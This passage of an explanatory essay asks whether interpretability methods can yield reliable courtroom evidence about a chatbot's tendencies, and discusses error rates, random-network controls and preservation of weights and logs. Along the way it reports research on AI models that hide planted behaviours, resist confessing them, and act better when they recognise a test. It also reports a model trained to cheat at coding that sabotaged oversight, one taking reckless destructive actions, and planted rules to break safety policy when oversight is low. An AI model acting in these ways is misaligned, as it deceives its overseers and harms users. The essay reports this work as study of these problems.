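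The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Of two similar tools, one wrote the beginning of the target's replies and reached 51.6%, and the other had the target write the user's lines and reached 53.2%.

The five internal tools helped only on models trained in certain ways. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. Honesty steering, which adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, did worst. It cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't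 have. A court should be very wary of a confession that an expert obtained this way.

The internal tools helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoder features and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 without internal tools, when a helper model wrote the beginnings of the audited model's replies.

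*AuditBench* may understate what an expert witness could do. The investigator was a fairly small model and had to discover the behaviour from scratch, whereas an expert in a lawsuit starts with a known answer and a suspicion to test. The results are more damaging to a company whose defence is that its own audit found nothing, because even with the best tool, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts.

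*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Readings from the activations helped a smaller model guess the secret. In two of the three settings, however, starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" worked more than 90% of the time, better than any internal method. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one contrary result, an audit in which prompts alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

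### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

The results of all these audits depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well internal tools worked still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into the model's normal training or copied them from another model.

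For an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, the researchers trained two kinds of model on their secrets without adding unrelated conversations, which made methods that use the models' internals look unrealistically effective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of how realistic such a model is. These measures correlate with audit results, but the paper does not establish that realism causes the differences in those results.

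A company's chatbot is unlikely to have acquired its faults from a few thousand examples of a single quirk. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent look for odd answers to real users' prompts, then edit each prompt and measure how often the oddity returned. In one case, Google's Gemma-3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

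Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, although similar tools had worked in audits of planted quirks. The researchers suggest that a planted quirk is easy to notice because it activates a concept that has no place in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, so a tool that detects it adds little unless it also shows the agent how that cause is linked to the behaviour. One tool described activations in ordinary sentences, but its descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

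The agents were not allowed to change activations in the test, because that would have come close to running the edited prompt. The result is therefore not evidence against interventions, but it does suggest that an expert who only reads activations will struggle to explain an ordinary model's habits. A full investigation using prompt edits cost only about one or two dollars.

### Persona directions

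The best internal evidence for a broad tendency comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they asked the trained model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

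They looked for the cause as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model to see whether it began to misbehave. They also subtracted the strongest directions from the badly trained models to see whether those stopped.
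4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The strongest feature was called the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the badly trained models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and suppressing features brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

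Persona vectors are a simpler method that needs no autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can build a persona vector from a short description of a trait. Like the race directions in the hiring experiment, the vector v is a difference between two averages, in this case the average activation from answers with the trait minus the average from answers without it. To steer the model, a researcher replaces each activation h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The researcher can also monitor the trait during a conversation by measuring how far the activations extend along v.

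A feature is useful in court only if it predicts behaviour that the researchers have not already observed. In the OpenAI experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had picked the feature partly for its rise in some of those same models. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provided better evidence. It scored zero on their main test of misbehaviour, but the feature had become more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

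The researchers also mixed good and bad training examples. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misbehaviour score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A plaintiff could call the feature's rise an early warning the developer should have acted on. The developer could reply that the feature rose in a model that still behaved well, and the experiment supports both descriptions.

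The relevance of a feature also depends on the kind of misbehaviour alleged. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. In the medicines case, where the complaint is a false statement, evidence that the toxic persona was active would be alarming but largely irrelevant.

### What developers report from internals

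AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. This kind of analysis had become routine by the card for Opus 4.7, published in April 2026. Staff built features for concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested, then reviewed training transcripts in which those features were unusually active.

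Behavioural tests are the ordinary way to measure a model's disposition, but if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score reveals little about how it treats real users. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic also reported significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5 and said it was "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning would miss some of it. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

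This experiment changes what the model represents about its situation without changing the prompt, which is hard to do by questioning the model. But the edit could also have made the model more deceptive for unrelated reasons, so an expert would need to compare it with random edits, as in the hiring case.

The sentence a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to quote is Anthropic's statement in the Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The evidence for awareness can't be checked against an independently known answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers use interpretability tools in system cards on the very questions that have no ground truth, and usually hedge the results. The researchers consider the tools' failure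 on questions with known answers a bad sign for the harder ones.

Anthropic's overall confidence has depended heavily on behaviour. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, keeps the estimate at "low". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model has scored best so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which consists of thousands of simulated scenarios.

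Outsiders have checked little of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release by sending it prompts through an interface for ten business days, and did not need the model's weights. It was studying whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment. Three METR staff members later assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Neither assessment independently checked what Anthropic had read from the activations.

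An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card's estimate of how often the model recognises a test is too low. It also objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, but not that the model is unsafe.

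### From steering to a tendency in use

Suppose the family's expert finds a "false reassurance" direction in the chatbot, strengthens it, and sees the chatbot repeatedly describe dangerous combinations as safe. This shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the chatbot tends to behave this way, because a safe model can contain the same direction. The original GPT-4o also contained a direction that made it misbehave when researchers strengthened it.

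The first question for the expert is how strongly she steered the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature does, but it sets the strength by how much interference the model can withstand, which may be far more than any real conversation produces.

The expert should therefore measure how active the direction is in ordinary use and how the chatbot behaves at those levels. The overall rate is then:

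rate in use = sum over all levels of (share of conversations at that level × chance of the behaviour at that level)

Suppose the direction has a strength of 1 in 99% of conversations and 4 in the other 1%, and that the chatbot gives false reassurance 0.1% of the time at strength 1 and 20% of the time at strength 4. The overall rate is about 0.3%. If the expert had steered the chatbot to a strength of 10 and reported a rate of 60%, she would have overstated the tendency by a factor of 200. But the breakdown by strength could still help the family, because if their conversation was at strength 4, the relevant rate is 20%.

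Later training can also remove a tendency quickly. The OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misbehaviour score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, although in a broader set of tests some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal. An expert who examines this year's weights may therefore learn little about last year's chatbot. But when a plaintiff seeks an injunction, the company can argue that it has retrained the model since the harm, so the plaintiff will need evidence from the current weights.

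The weights alone don't determine the tendency either. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every model they audited a hidden instruction that it was "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", the fictional assistant in its training documents. Tests of the same weights without that instruction might have shown much less of the planted behaviour. Filters can also reduce the behaviour that users see. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so those results may overstate what users would encounter. A claim about the chatbot as sold has to be based on tests of the whole system, with the operator's instructions, filters and settings in place.

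Such tests can measure a tendency without a theory of its cause. The Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the new model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. In the medicines case, an expert could replay real questions about drug combinations and count the model's false reassurances.

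An expert needs many replays to detect a rare tendency. If she sees no false reassurance in 1,000 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 cases in a million similar conversations. She could use internals to find the conversations in which the direction is most active and replay those more often, but she would then have to correct for that selection when estimating the overall rate.

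## How often are these methods wrong, and how would anyone know?

An expert who replays 1,000 conversations can give a margin of error for her result, because anyone can read the answers and count the false reassurances. There is usually no such count to support testimony that an instruction suppressed a warning inside the model. A known error rate is one of the four Daubert guidelines, and other forensic fields have a standard way of measuring it.

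### What a forensic error rate needs

To measure how often fingerprint examiners are wrong, researchers collect pairs of prints from volunteers, so they know which pairs came from the same finger. They make one print in each pair as faint or partial as prints from real crime scenes. Examiners who don't know the answers then judge every pair, and the researchers count both kinds of mistake:

false positive rate = wrong matches / pairs from different fingers

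false negative rate = missed matches / pairs from the same finger

Examiners can call a pair inconclusive, and the error rate depends on how researchers count those answers. Suppose examiners see 100 pairs of prints from different fingers, rule out a match in 60, call 38 inconclusive and wrongly declare 2 a match. The false positive rate is 2% of all pairs, but 3.2% of the pairs they gave a definite answer on. In 2016, PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, treated studies of this kind as essential for methods that rely on an examiner's judgement.

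For interpretability, a test case would consist of a model, a recorded text and a question, such as whether the operator's instruction changed the answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the factors that determine the right answer, such as the skills that make someone good at a job, and the factors that influenced the model's output, which can include irrelevant ones such as race. An expert who explains why a model rejected an applicant has to be right about what influenced the model. Those influences are hard to establish for real data, so the framework uses artificial data in which researchers can change one factor at a time.

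Most published figures are not error rates. A faithfulness of 87%, for example, means that a circuit reproduced 87% of a model's performance, not that 87% of such circuits are correct. Interpretability researchers also tend to choose the layers and prompts themselves, knowing what they hope to find, whereas fingerprint examiners in error-rate studies are blinded.

Better figures are hard to get because, as Karvonen and colleagues pointed out, interpretability is most needed for questions that have no known answers. They recommend scoring the tools on similar questions whose answers can be checked, and accept that the less similar the questions are, the less useful the score is. Fingerprint studies also use substitutes, with volunteers' prints in place of a burglar's, but it is much easier to judge how similar two smudged prints are than how similar two questions about a model are.

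*FALC* states that nobody has yet evaluated explanation methods for their forensic value. Most of these methods need valid input data, which investigators may not have. Nobody has quantified the uncertainty in their results either, which makes the results hard to defend in court. In the medicines case, the lack of input data matters less if the whole conversation survives, but the unquantified uncertainty is just as serious.

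*FALC* therefore recommends starting with audit results, version histories and internal policies, and turning to the model itself only as a last resort. The paper applies its framework to the public file on a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Of the 30 relevant items, 26 were company records of this sort, and none was the trained model. The researchers expect their classification to change as techniques mature.

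### Explanations of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can easily get one kind of ground truth by giving a network random weights. The network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned is false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

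The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found patterns in the activations that went with positive or negative reviews. A probe also did better than guessing at telling the two apart. The usual correction for multiple tests would remove the patterns, but the probe is a harder problem. Random layers scramble a text without destroying it, so "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations. The probe can learn from the labels which is which, even though the network itself has learned nothing.

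Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights from attribution maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and even interventions that test whether a network follows a given algorithm.

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four causes of such failures. A result may change with the sample or the settings, or come from running too many tests. Even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit the model poorly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, as with the XOR networks. The expert may also have measured something other than what she claims. For example, she may show that a probe can predict the label "dangerous" from the activations, then testify that the model recognised the danger. A larger sample helps with the first problem but does little about the others.

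The proposed remedy is to compare a result with an explicit alternative instead of with guessing. The simplest alternative is that a network with the same structure and random weights would have given the same result. The researcher applies the method to many such networks and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p-value means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

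This comparison made several results look much weaker. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the 100 random versions. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The researchers then tested whether Pythia-160M, another small model, represents where places are. They kept its table for turning tokens into numbers and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the table's output alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was far too large to be due to chance.

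The film-review result means that a probe's success on these sentences was no evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. It does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment. The models in these tests are also small.

### Running the control in the medicines case

Suppose the family's expert trains a probe to tell dangerous drug combinations from safe ones, and it classifies 90% of new conversations correctly. She wants to testify that the chatbot had worked out the danger. But the blood thinner warfarin interacts with many drugs, so a probe could do well simply by flagging every conversation that mentions it. She could test for this as follows:

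1. She writes down her claim, the test conversations, the score she will use and the alternative she wants to exclude.
2. She makes 100 copies of the chatbot, keeps the table for turning tokens into numbers, and replaces the weights of every layer with random ones.
3. She trains and tests a new probe on each copy in the same way as before. If she originally tried 36 layers and picked the best, she does the same for each copy.
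4. She counts the copies on which the probe reaches 90%.

If seven copies reach 90%, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, and she has not excluded the alternative. If none reach it, p is about 0.01. Even then, if the copies average 84%, the chatbot's training accounts for only six of the 90 points, and she should report both figures.

An expert can also shuffle the labels to learn how well the probe can do when there is nothing to find. She can use a version of the model saved earlier in training to learn whether the later training made a difference, which would matter if one company had trained the model and another had adapted it into a chatbot.

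*Dead Salmons* points out that many of these controls need little computation, because the expert does not have to retrain the model and some need only a single run. Controls for attribution graphs would probably need more, since each randomised copy would need its own transcoder.

A probe that works better on the chatbot than on its random copies is only weak evidence for the expert's claim, because the chatbot differs from those copies in many ways and her claim concerns only one of them. Her probe might, for instance, have learned to recognise worried users, who may ask about dangerous combinations more often. To rule this out, she would have to test it on worried users who ask about safe combinations.

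### Networks with a known answer

Tests on random networks can reveal a method's false positives but not its false negatives, because these networks contain no mechanism to miss. To count false negatives, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know.

For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a circuit they chose. They then used several methods to score the importance of every connection in the network. The best method had an AUC of 0.81, meaning it ranked a real connection above a false one 81% of the time. Random scores had an AUC of 0.44. Exact activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, had the lowest AUC, 0.28.

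Exact patching ranked first on the same task in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit for certain and the researchers could only score each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduced the model's behaviour. It ranked last on the network whose circuit was known. The researchers suggest that it may have suffered from using fewer examples, because it is slow, and from testing connections one at a time. A single network is weak evidence, but the result is awkward for an expert who relies on faithfulness.

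For real models, Mueller and colleagues measure how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full model:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best scores were 0.00 for arithmetic, 0.01 for the Mary-and-John sentences, 0.11 for easy school science questions and 0.18 for harder ones. The methods did worse on the more realistic tasks, and all four tasks were much simpler than a long conversation about medicines.

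The benchmark also tests whether a method can find a single concept. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one should answer 42. If researchers replace its representation of the carried one with the representation from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer should become 32. Swaps using a method trained on examples of the concept produced the predicted answer in up to 65% of tests on Llama, depending on the layer, but in at most 35% on Gemma-2 2B. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw activations.

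These concept tests leave out every example the model got wrong. This makes the results easier to interpret, but lawsuits are mostly about wrong answers.

A public benchmark, *MIB*, lets researchers measure progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used it, says teams found better circuits by combining several methods or filtering out connections with unstable effects. Teams also got much better at finding concepts by using more flexible, non-linear methods. But *Dead Salmons* warns that a flexible enough method can score well on such tests even if the network doesn't use the algorithm in question, so some of this progress may not be real.

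### Planted decision rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design of a forensic study. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and gave the rest no training in explanation.

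An AI examiner that did not know the rule saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the other 90. Comparing the results with those of an examiner that sees only the decisions matters because a tool can seem useful when ordinary questioning would have worked just as well. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the examiner saw besides the ten decisions | No training to explain | True explanation | False explanation |
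|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were true, but made results worse when they were false. Gradient methods helped a little in every setting, while autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Even with relevance patching, accuracy on models without explanations fell from 96.6% for rules with one factor to 60.8% for rules with four.

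The researchers also looked at why most of the tools failed. The autoencoder scores were no better than chance at showing whether the model's rule used a given fact. Several other tools mainly responded to which facts were in the prompt, not to which ones affected the decision.

An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the examiner. It gained only one or two percentage points over relevance patching, so better use of the existing tools may not help much.

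Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible but uncertain. The autoencoders and transcoders came from public collections made for the original Gemma, before the researchers planted the rules, which may have disadvantaged them. A commercial model may also represent a habit from its main training more clearly than a rule added afterwards.

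Nobody knows how well any of these scores apply to a leading commercial model. The largest model in *MIB* has eight billion weights, and Gemma-2-2B has about two billion. The studies also compare methods, but a court would hear from one expert who combined several methods and used her own judgement.

### Two published explanations of one network

Without a known answer, researchers have to rely on checking one another's work, which can go badly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published different accounts of how small networks perform a group operation they have learned, which is a kind of arithmetic like combining two shuffles of a pack of cards. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the two accounts as apparently valid but inconsistent with each other.

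Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add that both papers had passed peer review. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. If the two teams had testified as opposing experts before the third study, the judge would have heard contradictory conclusions, both reached by peer-reviewed methods.

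Small choices can produce such conflicts. In activation patching, the ranking of the most important components can change completely if researchers measure the effect in probabilities instead of raw scores. The choice of contrasting prompt also affects the result.

Lan and colleagues give several reasons why nobody routinely audits these choices. The field is young and has no agreed standards. Many criticisms and failed replications appear only in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where outsiders can't find them and they may disappear. Researchers also get little credit for checking other people's experiments, since careers depend on new papers.

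One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a study at any time after publication. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. For example, a guideline could be to run every method on a random model and confirm that the result gets worse. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted one of these, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

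Such a platform would help a lawyer find out whether anyone had tried and failed to repeat an expert's method, though it would not produce an error rate. It is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users. They admit that exhaustive tests on the largest models may cost too much. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between rival explanations by whether they make predictions that could turn out false, succeed on data that nobody had when they were proposed, and are hard to adjust to fit contradictory data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier complaint that heatmaps and similar pictures often build intuition without providing a testable claim. By that standard, an expert should not show a jury a heatmap without also explaining what result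 would have proved their interpretation of it wrong.

### How much a result allows an expert to claim

An experiment can be sound and still not support the testimony based on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to set out what each kind of result leaves open. They say that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and that researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. A method that looks only for features will describe the model in terms of features, even if the behaviour depends on something else.

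A useful distinction for a court is between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. When scientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depended on it, so the first result alone would have been misleading about what the region does. Similarly, if the expert disables a component and the chatbot stops saying "safe", the component may have carried the operator's instruction, or its loss may have disrupted later components that did. To tell which, she has to state what she thinks the component does and predict which other activations should change and which should not.

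An analyst can know what each component does without knowing how the components work together. When researchers silenced one side of a brain region in mice preparing a movement, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. Together, the two tests showed that either side could maintain the movement plan and help restore the other, which neither test could have shown alone. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation hold under other conditions. The algorithm may stay the same across versions of a model while the components that carry it out change.

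They report no new experiments and give no error rates, but their distinctions could help a judge limit testimony to what the evidence supports.

### Testing exact copies without limit

A trained model is in some ways much easier to study than other forensic evidence. An expert can copy its weights exactly and run the model as often as she likes, whereas testing can use up a DNA sample and repeated questioning can change a witness's memory. *Dead Salmons* notes that researchers can see every part of the system, make any intervention and build their own random networks for comparison, none of which neuroscientists can do with a human brain.

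Using more interventions can also rule out explanations that pass simpler tests. The paper gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is on if at least one of them is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one containing only B. But if a researcher forces A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which the circuit containing only B can't explain. Forcing B on while the input is off rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the true explanation, with both components, remains. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

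Each expert could also file her predictions with the court, along with the layers, prompts and controls she intends to use, before a neutral technician runs the tests. Psychologists began registering their analyses in advance after many published findings failed to replicate.

A court could measure the error rate of the expert's method on the chatbot in the case. The technician would collect conversations about medicines and delete the operator's instruction from each to see whether the answer changed. He would pick 100 conversations where the answer changed and 100 where it didn't, and give the expert the original texts and activations without the results. She would then say in which conversations the instruction had made a difference, without being allowed to run the edited versions herself.

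Suppose she picks 80 of the 100 conversations in which the instruction mattered and 10 of the 100 in which it did not. Her false negative rate is 20% and her false positive rate is 10%, although with only 100 cases the actual false positive rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Her likelihood ratio is 8, so a positive finding would raise a 50% probability that the instruction mattered to about 89%. The test has ground truth, realistic conditions, a blind examiner and a count of both kinds of error. It would also be hard, since the tools that Karvonen and colleagues gave their AI agents did not help with a similar task.

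The court could answer the question in this test by deleting the instruction from the disputed conversation and running the model again. But the family would need the activations to prove that the chatbot recognised the drug interaction and gave a reassuring answer anyway. Editing the text can't reveal whether it did, so the technician would not know which of the expert's answers were right. He could train copies of the chatbot to hide a drug interaction that they know about and test the expert on those, but her error rate on the copies might be very different from her error rate on the original.

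## Can the other side obtain the weights and the records it needs?

A technician could run that blind test only with the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds the weights. The family may have nothing more than a copy of the conversation. To examine the answer properly, their expert would need:

- the exact weights that produced it, compressed in the same way
- everything the model read, including the operator's hidden instruction, any retrieved documents and any reasoning the user never saw
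- the serving settings, such as the temperature, the seed and the software version, and a record of which model handled the request, since some services divide requests among several models
- enough computing power to run the model, and permission to run her own code on it

Any transcoder or sparse autoencoder the developer had already trained for the model would also help, as would copies of the model saved earlier in training, which she could use as controls.

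### What disappears first

When investigators examine an ordinary computer, they start by collecting whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha et al. adapted this rule to AI systems and ranked the evidence from most to least volatile:

1. Activations and other working numbers in the chip's memory, which the next request may overwrite
2. The full context as the model received it, which usually disappears with the request unless the server logged it
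3. Traffic to and from outside tools, which investigators can recover only if someone was capturing it at the time
4. The memory of the host computer and of the software that manages an agent
5. Server logs, if the operator had switched logging on
6. The document store that the system searches, which changes as people add and remove documents
7. An agent's saved memory and the records of its actions
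8. The weights and earlier saved versions of them
9. The training data and the records of training

An interpretability expert can recompute the first item only if she has the second. The last two items are the most durable, but the developer usually keeps them. Dehghantanha et al. point out that the party first affected by an incident therefore often has the most difficulty obtaining the evidence that could best explain it.

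Logs can become a separate dispute, as they did in the copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The plaintiffs raised OpenAI's deletion of ChatGPT logs with the court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that she at first refused to order wholesale preservation. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside the logs it would otherwise delete. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, gives as the reason that even short-lived data can be critical once a lawsuit begins. The two sides later agreed to end this duty, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their agreement on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing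 Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the district court upheld two orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with the users' identities removed. The family's expert could use similar logs to estimate how often the chatbot gives false reassurance, but they are less suitable for recomputing the model's activations. Replacing a name with a placeholder would change the text the model reads, and in the hiring experiment changing a name was enough to change decisions. If she needs the original activations, the court has to protect privacy in some other way.

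In the US, a company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The family's lawyers should therefore write to the developer and the operator early, and name the context, settings and weights as evidence to preserve. They can also ask a court to act quickly. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) asked a San Francisco court for expedited discovery and a restraining order against OpenAI, with a hearing set for four days after Doe filed her complaint.

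### Proving which version gave the answer

A provider may update or retire a model without announcing it, and one product name can cover several sets of weights. By the time the family sues, the chatbot may be running different weights from those that gave the answer. The missing safeguard is what Dehghantanha et al. call "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model version, configuration, document store and serving context that produced it. They note that the EU's AI Act points towards such a record by requiring automatic event logs for high-risk systems, but doesn't define it.

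A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would solve part of the problem. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code. If the provider recorded the hash of the weights with every answer and signed the record, an expert could later confirm that the file she received matched the recorded hash. She would still have to trust that the server had recorded the hash of the weights that produced the answer. She could check that with the activation fingerprints described earlier, but only if the provider had saved them.

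If there is no attestation but the developer has kept several versions, the recorded answer can help to identify the right one. The expert runs the conversation through versions A and B and compares the probabilities that each gives to the recorded tokens:

likelihood ratio = ∏ pA(tᵢ) / pB(tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and the formula multiplies the ratios across all tokens in the answer. If version A gives the tokens probabilities that are 2% higher on geometric average, the ratio for a 500-token answer is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000 to 1 in favour of A. She needs the full context and the temperature to calculate this ratio. The ratio also can't show that the answer came from version C, which the developer deleted.

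Old versions of a model are cheap to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one disk, so a developer would struggle to argue that keeping the right set of weights was too burdensome. The developer should also keep the software that ran them, because old weights may not run the same way, or at all, on new systems.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha et al. argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first on what she can access. They distinguish three levels of access and follow each through an investigation.

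| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investigator | The model's owner | A company that uses someone else's model | An outside regulator |
| Available evidence | Weights, training data and training records, as well as the logs | Logs, prompts, hidden instructions, document store and records of agents' actions | Inputs, outputs and timing |
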